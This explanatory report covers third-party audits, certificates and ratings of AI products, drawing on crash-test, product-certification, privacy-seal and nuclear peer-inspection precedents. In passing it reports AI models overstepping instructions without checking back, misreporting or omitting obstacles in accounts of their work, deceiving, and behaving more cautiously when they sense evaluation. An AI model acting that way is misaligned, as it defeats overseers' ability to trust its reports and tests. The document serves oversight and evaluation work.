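# Third-Party Auditing and Rating of AI Products with Access to Company Data

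## What third-party audits and ratings of AI products are

In a third-party audit of an AI product, a body independent of both the company and its customers checks the company's claims, product or practices against stated criteria. The product might be a chatbot, a coding assistant or a tutoring app. The criteria might come from a law, a published standard or the company's own promises. Accountants routinely audit company accounts, and laboratories routinely test electrical goods, but such checks are new for AI, and people still use the word "audit" for very different amounts of work.

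Car testing illustrates the differences between evaluations, ratings, certificates and audits. An evaluation tests what a product does, as when a laboratory drives a car into a barrier and measures the forces on a dummy. A rating grades products on a common scale, like the stars a buyer sees in the showroom. A certificate is a pass-or-fail statement that a product meets a published standard, such as the one issued after a roadworthiness test. An audit also examines the company behind the product. A carmaker's auditor might compare the firm's brake-test records with its advertising, interview engineers, repeat some of the tests and then give an opinion. Evaluations are therefore one source of evidence in an audit, alongside documents and interviews. Auditors call the company they examine the auditee.

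Published definitions differ on what the auditor examines. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adopts a definition from a recent book, in which an audit is a systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The difference matters in practice because an outsider can test a chatbot without the company's help but needs that help to read the company's incident log.

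The "party" in "third-party" is whoever does the checking. A vacuum-cleaner maker that tests its own batteries performs a first-party check. A chain of shops that inspects the vacuum cleaners before agreeing to stock them performs a second-party check, because it is a customer with a stake in the deal. An independent laboratory that tests the batteries performs a third-party check. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, used the battery example when he spoke to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. All three kinds exist in AI. A developer tests its own model, a bank tries out a chatbot before signing a contract, and an outside research group tests the same chatbot on behalf of neither the developer nor the bank. Diakopoulos would call a product team's check of its own work an evaluation or assurance exercise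 rather than an audit.

### Why published information is not enough

AI companies already publish a good deal about safety. A major release usually comes with a system card, in which the developer describes the model, the safety tests and the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than seventy pages long and includes sections on users under 18, conversations about mental health and deception in coding tasks. Someone willing to read all that could fairly ask what an auditor would add.

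Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why public information is not enough. Some details are confidential for good reason. A full description of a safety filter would help people bypass it, and developers already withhold parts of their analysis of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon. Other details are public but hard to interpret, such as a test score when the reader does not know the test conditions or whether the model's training data included the questions. The company also chooses what to publish, so a reader of a system card cannot tell whether the developer softened a bad result or left it out.

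Brundage and colleagues think companies should publish more than they do, which would help with the last of these problems but not with information that ought to stay secret. They also expect a smaller share of the evidence to be public in the future, partly because developers may keep some of their most dangerous systems for internal use, where outsiders can't try them.

OpenAI's handling of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shows how little information can reach the public. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the model's release after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and the company confirmed the decision the same day. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and include it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model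 After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could fail to accurately report what it had done.

This is a success in one respect, because OpenAI's staff found a problem and the company gave up a launch over it. But the public learned of it from a newspaper, which gave the verdict and a short description of the behaviour. A customer might reasonably want to know how OpenAI measured deception, how far the model fell short, and whether models already on sale had passed the same tests. Those answers are in OpenAI's records. OpenAI usually publishes such results on a website that it describes as covering "deployed AI systems", where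 a shelved model has no obvious place. In October the company used that site to publish its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

Companies do sometimes publish unfavorable findings about their own products. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and reported in their system card that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the company credit for several plain admissions. Such admissions make a system card more believable, but readers still can't tell what the company left out. An auditor with inside access could check.

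### What an assessor can see

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model's answers are useful. When a user enters a question as text, a computer uses those numbers to calculate an answer. An AI product combines the model with other components, such as hidden instructions, filters and a memory of earlier conversations.

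With black-box access, an assessor can send the model questions, by hand or by program, and study its answers, roughly as a user can. With grey-box access, the assessor can also see or change part of the system. For example, they might read the hidden instructions, turn off a filter to see what the model would have answered without it, or read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. White-box access includes the model's parameters, so the assessor can trace its calculations or retrain it.

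The benefits of more access do not always outweigh the risks to security and privacy, and Diakopoulos argues for matching access to the question. Black-box testing can reveal a lot about whether a chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice to someone who says she is 13. An auditor does better with access to the model's weights when checking whether a little extra training would remove its safeguards. For questions about the company, such as whether managers overrode a warning, an auditor needs documents and people who can explain them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily."

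### Who does the work at the end of 2026

Most of the best-known assessors are research organisations that became evaluators because few others had the skills. METR, a non-profit based in California, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. It has also reviewed Anthropic's internal assessment of sabotage risk, the danger that a model might secretly work against the people using it. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for grading confidence in an audit's conclusion, and they count METR's review among the first audits to reach even the lowest level. Apollo Research, which began in London, specialises in testing for deception. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section for Apollo's evaluation of the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended.

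Transluce is an independent non-profit laboratory led by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In August 2026 its researchers gave leading models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when they believed they were talking to AI laboratory staff. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models do not, which makes it harder for an assessor to tell from the chain of thought whether a test was realistic.

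Government institutes have had some of the deepest access. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, by agreement with the developers, and in some collaborations they have tried out access to chains of thought and internal documents. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. This is good evidence that outsiders catch problems insiders miss, although it comes from companies that volunteered. The UK institute also has sections in OpenAI's recent system cards, and its findings are not always favorable. Mowshowitz put those on GPT-6.2 under the heading "Misaligned!"

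Accredited assurance firms come from the older trade of certifying companies against published standards. An accreditation body has formally recognised them as competent and impartial. One standard they use is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Their staff typically read policies, sample records and interview employees, but seldom examine a model's parameters. They may therefore know a good deal about a company's procedures but rather little about how its chatbot responds to a distressed user.

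Consumer raters can assess AI products without access to company data. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews films, games and apps for families, also publishes risk ratings of AI products, and the Youth AI Safety Institute concentrates on risks to children. Consumer raters can sign up as ordinary customers, test what a child or parent would encounter, and publish without asking permission. They usually cannot see how often the same failure occurs among real users, because the company holds those figures.

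### AVERI and the idea of frontier AI auditing

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) often appears in discussions of AI auditing, but it is a non-profit think tank and does not offer audits itself. Brundage co-founded it after seven years at OpenAI and launched it publicly in January 2026. It aims to make outside auditing of the most advanced AI effective and universal through research, draft standards and policy work. "We're not trying to get all the Fortune 500 companies as customers," Brundage told Kahn. He expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new start-ups, to do the audits. However, *The Launch of AVERI* also mentions plans for pilot audits with companies to show that such auditing is feasible.

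At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for AI and would benefit from auditors who check whether companies meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others have offered AVERI free use of their models. Brundage says no single donor supplies most of the money.

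The most widely discussed definition in the field comes from a paper that Brundage and colleagues published alongside the launch. In frontier AI auditing, as they define it, auditors use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available.

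The definition leaves out companies that merely build AI products on someone else's model, as many makers of tutoring apps and customer-service bots do. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits of apps and models depend on each other, because an audit of such an app can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. A parent can learn little about the app's age check from a clean audit of the model.

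The authors concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist. They surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access. They also found problems that better access alone would not fix. Assessments were done once, and companies often changed their systems afterwards without inviting evaluators back. A conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of such a change. Evaluators worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, so regulators and the public usually could not see who had controlled the timing, the scope or the right to publish. Some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them.

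The work also focused on models, with much less attention to filters, monitoring, management and safety culture. Brundage and colleagues warn of an "abstraction error", in which an assessor tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model may refuse every dangerous request in laboratory tests but be released in a product with a misconfigured filter.

Many of the paper's 48 authors work for bodies that perform or would benefit from audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions. They know the contracts and access terms first-hand, but they also have an interest in more such work. Outsiders still agree with them on the basic point. Krywko, writing in September 2026, found that there was still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors co-founded by AVERI, has issued a first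 standard, AEF-1, which Brundage himself rates as an early "bronze standard".

The remaining weakness is that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill. When Brundage and colleagues did their survey, participation was voluntary and only a few developers took part. Evaluators relied on those companies for access and sometimes for money. A laboratory that tests vacuum cleaners can buy one in a shop if the manufacturer stops cooperating. If an AI developer stops cooperating, an evaluator can still buy a subscription to the chatbot, but it loses access to early versions, internal test results and staff.

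## Choosing between an audit, a certificate and a rating

Some forms of assessment require more cooperation from the company than others. Other industries have used audits, certificates and ratings for decades, and in a few of them researchers have measured whether safety improved.

### Crash-test ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit that car insurers fund, began rating cars in 1995. Its engineers grade each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor, based largely on cabin damage and readings from crash-test dummies. For crash tests at its own site, it buys cars from dealers "just like an ordinary consumer", according to IIHS-HLDI's *About our tests*. Euro NCAP, its European counterpart, awards up to five stars. Neither body can stop a carmaker from selling a bad car, and both rely on buyers to consider the results they publish.

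Drivers of highly rated cars die less often. When two similar vehicles collide head-on, the driver of a car rated good in IIHS's original frontal test is 46% less likely to die than the driver of a car rated poor (IIHS, 2025). For the original side test, the difference is 70% after adjusting for the driver's age and gender and the vehicle's type and weight (IIHS, *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk*, 2011). The difference is only 12% for the "small overlap" test, in which a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. But that figure covers frontal crashes of every kind, because federal records don't identify small overlap crashes (IIHS, *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, 2023). The benefit in the crashes that the test imitates is probably larger.

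Swedish researchers have checked Euro NCAP's star ratings against police records. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, compared the two cars in each collision, which largely cancels out differences in crash severity. In collisions involving a three-star car, 127 drivers of those cars died or were severely injured, against 208 drivers of the other cars. For two-star cars the numbers were nearly equal, at 135 and 146. After correcting for weight, they estimated that three- and four-star cars were about 30% safer than two-star and unrated cars, though they found no difference in minor injuries. In 2019 Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, in *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, used data from 202,360 two-car crashes and found that the risk of fatal injury was 40% lower in five-star cars than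 in two-star cars, give or take 16 percentage points.

These comparisons show that ratings predict safety, but they don't show that ratings improve it. Lie and Tingvall point out that a manufacturer with high safety standards will tend to do well in the tests anyway. Carmakers also tune their cars to the test, which is better evidence that ratings change cars.

When IIHS introduced the small overlap test in 2012, about 10% of the vehicles it tested earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles. But the institute was testing only the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. The Toyota RAV4 would have earned a poor one, with its structure pushing 13 inches further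 into the cabin than in the driver-side test. The engineers also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, and both did well. Testers in right-hand-drive countries already ran that test on the opposite side of the car, so manufacturers had a reason to strengthen both sides.

Carmakers had strengthened whichever side was tested. Passengers got less protection than the published grade suggested, which is a real fault in the rating, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the test was changing the designs. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and by 2023 virtually every vehicle it tested earned a good rating on both sides. In 2021 it also raised the energy of its side test by 82%, because people were still dying in more severe side crashes.

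Crash-test bodies use more data from carmakers than their reputation suggests. IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) allows established carmakers to submit video and sensor readings from some of their own tests. Once the institute has settled the rating, it keeps only summary figures and destroys the rest. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impacts Protocol* (2026), carmakers predict the head injury a pedestrian would suffer at each point on a grid across the front of the car, and Euro NCAP's testers then strike some of those points to check the predictions. An AI rater could similarly ask a company for the results of thousands of test conversations, then choose a sample to rerun.

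### Product certificates

UL, which began in the United States in 1894 as Underwriters Laboratories, tests samples of a product against a published safety standard. Its inspectors later visit the factory to check that the maker is still producing what UL tested. Brundage and colleagues note that the UL mark goes on 22 billion products a year. Much of the pressure to get a mark comes from retailers and insurers, who want proof that goods are safe before they stock or cover them.

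The most striking evidence of UL's effect comes from hairdryers, which can electrocute someone who drops one in the bath. Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, reports that such deaths fell from an average of 13 a year to one death in seven years after UL toughened its standard in the early 1990s. Reed writes for Common Sense Media, which wants similar testing for AI. American bathrooms were also getting safer sockets then, but the new standard probably contributed to so steep a fall.

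In the European Union, the makers of most goods may themselves declare that a product meets the rules. For riskier products, they must hire an approved outside certifier, called a notified body. The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which certified its products. In March 2010, after a rise in safety reports and inconsistent answers from the company, French regulators inspected PIP's premises. They found that PIP had been using industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone in the approved design (Taylor Wessing, *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*).

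TÜV Rheinland has maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the certifier.

There was evidence of PIP's fraud in its paperwork as well as in its implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland, argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud (Taylor Wessing, 2017). The amount of approved gel that PIP bought was clearly inconsistent with the number of implants it sold, and comparing the two figures would have given the certifier reason to question the company. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that France's highest court later faulted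 the certifier for not reviewing those records.

Courts disagreed for years about whether certifiers of medical devices had to make unannounced inspections. The European Court of Justice (2017) held that these certifiers, called notified bodies, had no general duty to do so or to examine devices. In two rulings in 2024, France's highest court held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced visits, or visits prompted by the circumstances, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*. Notified bodies had always been free to make unannounced visits but did not do so routinely, as FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit* notes. EU law now requires them to visit makers of medical devices such as implants unannounced at least once every five years.

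The certifier of an AI product can do the same kind of arithmetic. If a company promises that a person reviews every conversation its filter flags for self-harm, the certifier can compare the number of flags with the hours the reviewers worked.

A certificate is weaker still when the company does most of the checking. US aviation regulators gradually handed more certification work to manufacturers, and Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests in this work, but in internal surveys 39% of them perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress limited how much manufacturers may certify for themselves.

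### Privacy seals and children's data

Privacy seals are certificates for websites and apps, which makes them the closest commercial precedent for an AI safety badge. Their record is poor. TRUSTe, a US company, let websites display its seal if their privacy practices met its requirements. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) compared sites with and without the seal, using data from a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and malicious downloads. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy by that measure, compared with 2.5% of the whole sample.

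Edelman attributed this to adverse selection. Dubious sites gain much more from a badge than well-known shops, which customers already trust, so dubious sites will be the keenest applicants if the badge is easy to get. TRUSTe certified privacy practices and never promised that a site was free of spam, but visitors could hardly be expected to see the difference. Sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was harder to get, were slightly safer than average.

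In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it said it performed. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

US law on children's online privacy gives such programmes an official role. Companies generally need a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. The FTC can approve an industry programme as a "safe harbour", and a company that follows the programme's rules then counts as complying with the law. In 2017 TRUSTe, which ran one of these programmes, reached a $100,000 settlement with New York's attorney general, who had found that its scans for tracking software missed most or all of the children's pages on some of the sites it certified. In 2021 the FTC removed another programme, run by Aristotle International, from its approved list after raising concerns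 about its monitoring of members.

Enforcement cases like these show that the programmes can fail, but not how a typical member treats children's data. Regulators considering a similar arrangement for AI should require each certifier to report regularly how many products it tests, rejects and expels. Without those figures, a certifier that never turns anyone away can look the same as one with unusually careful clients.

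### Content ratings

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the US games industry set up in 1994, gives video games age ratings such as T for Teen and M for Mature. For a boxed game, the publisher fills in a questionnaire and sends a video showing the most extreme content. Trained raters watch the video and agree on a rating, usually without playing the game. The ESRB tests some games after release and can fine publishers that leave something out. Many downloadable games and apps get their ratings automatically from the publisher's answers.

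Parents and shops act on game ratings. The FTC used to send unaccompanied teenagers to try to buy M-rated games, and the share who succeeded fell from 85% in 2000 to 13% in 2013. The ratings changed what shops would sell to children, but this doesn't show that children were better off.

The method depends on the publisher knowing and disclosing what is in the product. In 2005 players of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* unlocked a sex scene that the developers had disabled but left on the disc. The raters hadn't seen it. The ESRB changed the rating from M to Adults Only and told publishers to disclose hidden content.

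For a chatbot this difficulty is much greater, because most of the content does not exist until a user asks for it, so the company can't submit a recording of the worst conversation its product will ever have. Disclosure works better for fixed features, such as whether the app shows advertising, remembers earlier conversations or offers romantic role-play. A label listing these features would be useful to parents, and a rater could check it in an afternoon.

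### Peer inspection

US nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants visits each plant, watches people work, reads records and interviews employees. This gives INPO far deeper access than any crash-test laboratory has. INPO gives the plant's owner a report and a score but does not publish them. The industry's mutual insurer takes the scores into account.

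Serious incidents at American plants became much rarer over the following decades, but INPO's share of the credit is uncertain because the regulator also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that peer pressure worked because a disaster at one plant would threaten them all. His account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania also shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little result. In 1987 the regulator shut it down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put heavy pressure on the owner, whose top executives left. Peer inspectors seem to be most effective when a regulator backs them.

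OpenAI and Anthropic tried a small version of this in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the findings that August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models kept errors down in one test of factual accuracy by declining to answer up to 70% of the questions. According to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, the two companies have also come close to a deal on stress tests.

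The 2025 exchange covered only models. Neither company sent people to read the other's incident records or interview its staff, as INPO would have done. Such visits would also be harder to arrange, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, whereas most American electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies and lost nothing by showing a neighbour around. But a rival laboratory has skills and equipment that few independent assessors can match, and these two were willing to publish unflattering results about each other.

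### How far the crash-test analogy holds

Supporters of AI ratings like to compare them to crash tests. Common Sense Media promised "independent crash testing" when it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in 2026. Duffy's report on the launch, *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*, noted a difficulty with this comparison, since a car may not change much after it goes on sale, while AI models can gain new capabilities and new risks every week or month.

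Cars are starting to have the same problem, because carmakers now update their software. Euro NCAP has responded with rules that AI raters could copy. It tests cars with the latest software and publishes the version number, under its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025). Its *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) requires the carmaker to confirm every 12 months that the hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes would still meet the criteria. If the carmaker doesn't, Euro NCAP can suspend the rating. A yearly check would be too slow for a chatbot, but a rater could require a notice with every significant update. The rater would still depend on the company to send that notice, because a company can rewrite a chatbot's hidden instructions overnight without any change that users can see.

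A chatbot also answers the same question differently each time, while a crash is fairly repeatable. Running enough tests mostly solves this problem. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 200 conversations about dieting, a rater who holds 100 such conversations has a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. With 600 conversations, the chance falls to about 5%. Crash testers can't easily crash 600 cars, but an AI rater can run 600 conversations automatically and publish the failure rate instead of a single pass or fail.

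Preparation for the test is a harder problem. Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* explains that carmakers know the protocols in advance, and this does little harm because a stronger car is also stronger in similar crashes on the road. A developer that trains its model on published test questions may improve little beyond the answers to those questions. Transluce found that some models also answer more cautiously when they believe laboratory staff are asking. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. AI raters therefore need to keep some questions secret and make their test accounts look like ordinary ones.

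The analogy with car safety ratings is weakest when researchers try to check grades against real outcomes. They could do this for IIHS and Euro NCAP ratings because police record crashes and the cars involved. Nobody keeps a comparable public record of harmful chatbot conversations, and the companies hold the logs. Until outsiders can compare ratings with what happens to real users, an AI safety grade will depend on the rater's judgement that the tests resemble real life.

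Raters can answer the complaint about constant change by retesting often and dating every result. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, told Duffy that a separate institute would allow more frequent research. Equipment costs also favour frequent retesting of AI. A Euro NCAP assessment can use up to four cars, according to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*, while much of an AI test can run again automatically after each release. A statement that a chatbot failed 3 of 600 conversations on a given date remains true after an update, even if parents should give it less weight. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that audit findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Raters could similarly grey out a grade when the product changes and restore it after a retest. A crash-test scheme is therefore workable for AI if the rater has the money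 to keep testing after the launch publicity fades.

### Matching the form to the decision

A parent choosing an app needs a comparison that is free, quick to read and based on the product children actually use. A rating from outside tests best meets these needs. The parent should check the rating's date and whether the testers posed as children of the right age. A certificate for the company's management procedures is much less useful, since a company can follow good procedures and still sell an app that is wrong for a nine-year-old.

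A business buyer can ask for more because it has a contract to offer. A school district or bank might use ratings to draw up a shortlist, require a certificate as a minimum, and ask the finalist for an audit report on the claims that matter to it. The buyer will still need to test the product in its own setting.

Regulators often want to know whether a company's statements are true, and only an audit examines the records that could show this. They might also accept certificates where there are too many products to audit individually, provided someone checks the certifiers. Auditors need checking too. The US Congress tightened the rules for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed, and a randomised experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, found that auditors reported more honestly when the factories no longer chose and paid them.

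Insurers face the same adverse selection that Edelman found among websites, because the companies most at risk are the most eager to buy cover. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits could give insurers the verified, standardised information they need to tell good risks from bad ones. An insurer can act on that information by raising the premium, excluding a risk or refusing the policy, as nuclear insurers could with INPO's scores.

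| Form | What the assessor examines | Inside access | Who acts on the result | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from outside tests, such as IIHS and Euro NCAP | The product as customers get it | Little, though companies may supply test data | Buyers, and companies that want their custom | Parents choosing an app; business buyers drawing up a shortlist |
| Rating from disclosures, such as ESRB | The company's answers and samples of content | Only what the company discloses | Parents, shops and app stores | Parents checking fixed features, such as advertising or role-play |
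| Certificate, such as UL or a notified body | Product samples or procedures, against a published standard | Moderate, sometimes with site visits | Retailers, business buyers and regulators | Business buyers setting a minimum; regulators with many similar products |
| Audit | The company's claims, records, staff and product | Deep | Regulators, boards, insurers and large customers | Regulators checking a company's statements; insurers pricing cover; business buyers with a lot at stake |
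| Peer inspection, such as INPO | Daily operations and safety culture | Deep but confidential | The company's managers, and insurers that see the scores | Insurers with access to the results; companies learning from one another |

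## Setting the scope and the standard

Before testing anything, an auditor has to decide what to examine and what standard to judge it against. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has 2 million users and 10 million conversations a week. The company claims that the chatbot detects at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, such as a user writing that she plans to kill herself; that it places under-18s in a teen mode; and that staff review flagged crises within one hour.

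The auditor could examine the model, the product or the whole company. Testing the model alone would reveal little about these claims, because a separate filter detects the crises and the account system assigns the teen mode. Testing the finished product would reveal much about both the filter and the account system. But no outside test can show how long a flagged conversation waits for a reviewer early on a Sunday morning, so the auditor needs access to the company's records and staff to check that claim.

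Auditing a company against its own claims makes sense because customers rely on them, but a company that claims little can pass easily. The law applies whatever the company advertises, but it may not cover the harm in question. An outside standard makes companies easier to compare, if it suits the product. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining all three, with the company's safety policies and its industry's best practice among the criteria.

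### Which risks to cover

Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into four categories. Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, such as by writing malware or committing fraud. Unintended behaviour means the system does something neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting important files. Information security covers people stealing or tampering with models and data. Social effects, which the paper calls "emergent social phenomena", arise from people's interactions with an AI system and include emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm.

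They compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve a frontier AI system, such as self-driving car incidents, and those that didn't cause very serious harm. This test is easy to pass, because the categories are broad and a list of incidents will miss gradual harm. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out slow changes across society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

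Information security is the only category that all the reviewed company policies and regulations cover fully. The policies of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly cover the other three categories (misuse, unintended behaviour and social effects). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI developers, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour but do not cover social effects. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act has the widest coverage, with gaps only on social effects.

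The example company's claims are mostly about social effects. Even if the two state laws applied to it, an auditor who checked only against those laws could pass the company without finding out how its chatbot responds to a suicidal user. Other laws, such as consumer protection laws, may also apply, but the company's own claims are a more useful standard here.

Company policies are often too vague to audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored AI developers' policies, and every one fell below 25% for defining how much risk the developer would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. Most developers also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment, so an auditor should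 record the date of the policy version it used as the standard.

### How a correct finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of abstraction error, the mistake of judging the whole from one part. The simplest is to audit only the best-behaved system. AI companies run many versions of their models at once, including previews for partners, custom versions for large customers and internal tools with wide permissions. Suppose the example company's main app handles crises well, but the company also sells tutoring firms an older version with no crisis filter. An auditor who tested only the main app could report accurately on it, but a school that used that report to judge the whole company would be badly misled.

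Configuration drift can make a true finding out of date. A week after the audit, the company might make its filter less sensitive because reviewers were struggling with the number of flags. The filter would then miss more disclosures, even though the model had not changed. Sometimes the auditor tests a trial copy whose settings already differ from the public product's.

*Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board, lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model version, edited hidden instructions, different filters, added tools or memory, and a new group of users. AIUC would usually retest only what the change affects. That seems sensible for a product that changes every week, provided the company can show that the rest has stayed the same.

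Safe parts can also combine unsafely. The chatbot might have a filter that reliably flags alarming messages and a memory feature that condenses each conversation into a short note. On Monday a user writes that he wants to die, and the filter flags the conversation. The memory feature stores a note that he has been feeling low. On Tuesday he asks how many of his tablets would be too many. The filter checks the new message and the note, and neither is alarming enough to trigger a flag. Separate tests of the filter and the memory feature could easily miss this. Conversely, strong filters and monitoring may keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe.

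A company can also protect its product well and its internal systems badly. The public chatbot might have secure logins and close monitoring for abuse, while the model's parameters are stored on a server that hundreds of employees and contractors can reach. A thief who copied the parameters could run the model without the chatbot's filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have lost research secrets to theft, and think there have probably been many similar cases that the public doesn't know about.

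They therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its models and systems, its governance and its computing hardware. Hardware matters because records of its use could reveal a large training run or an internal system that the company had not mentioned.

An audit on that scale is expensive, and a narrower one can still be useful if readers know how narrow it is. AIUC suggests recording the exact configuration, the date and scope of testing, the version of the criteria, any unresolved findings and the changes that would require a reassessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may otherwise take a limited result as approval of the whole system. She runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the subject but also sees how such reports are produced.

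### Certificates for procedures and certificates for products

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, a certifier checks that the company has policies, names people responsible for them, assesses its risks and follows its own procedures. ISO (2025) has issued separate rules for the certifiers.

A certificate under this standard is evidence that the company has organised itself to manage AI risk. That matters because a company with nobody in charge of its crisis filter is unlikely to keep the filter working for long. But the certificate does not show that the filter works today. The example company could test the filter carefully every month, as its procedure requires, and record a detection rate of 70% each time while it planned improvements.

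The AIUC-1 standard, which AIUC launched in 2025, requires testing the product itself. It applies to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, often using tools such as a web browser. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. After the company and its assessors agree which agents to cover, AIUC looks for gaps and helps the company close them. AIUC then tests the system with hostile scenarios, and an independent auditor decides whether the evidence meets the standard. According to Sensiba, another auditing firm, the auditor must review production code, settings and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts.

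Some of the requirements would suit the example chatbot. For example, the list of controls that LatticeFlow publishes includes third-party testing for harmful outputs, such as high-risk advice and deception, at least every three months.

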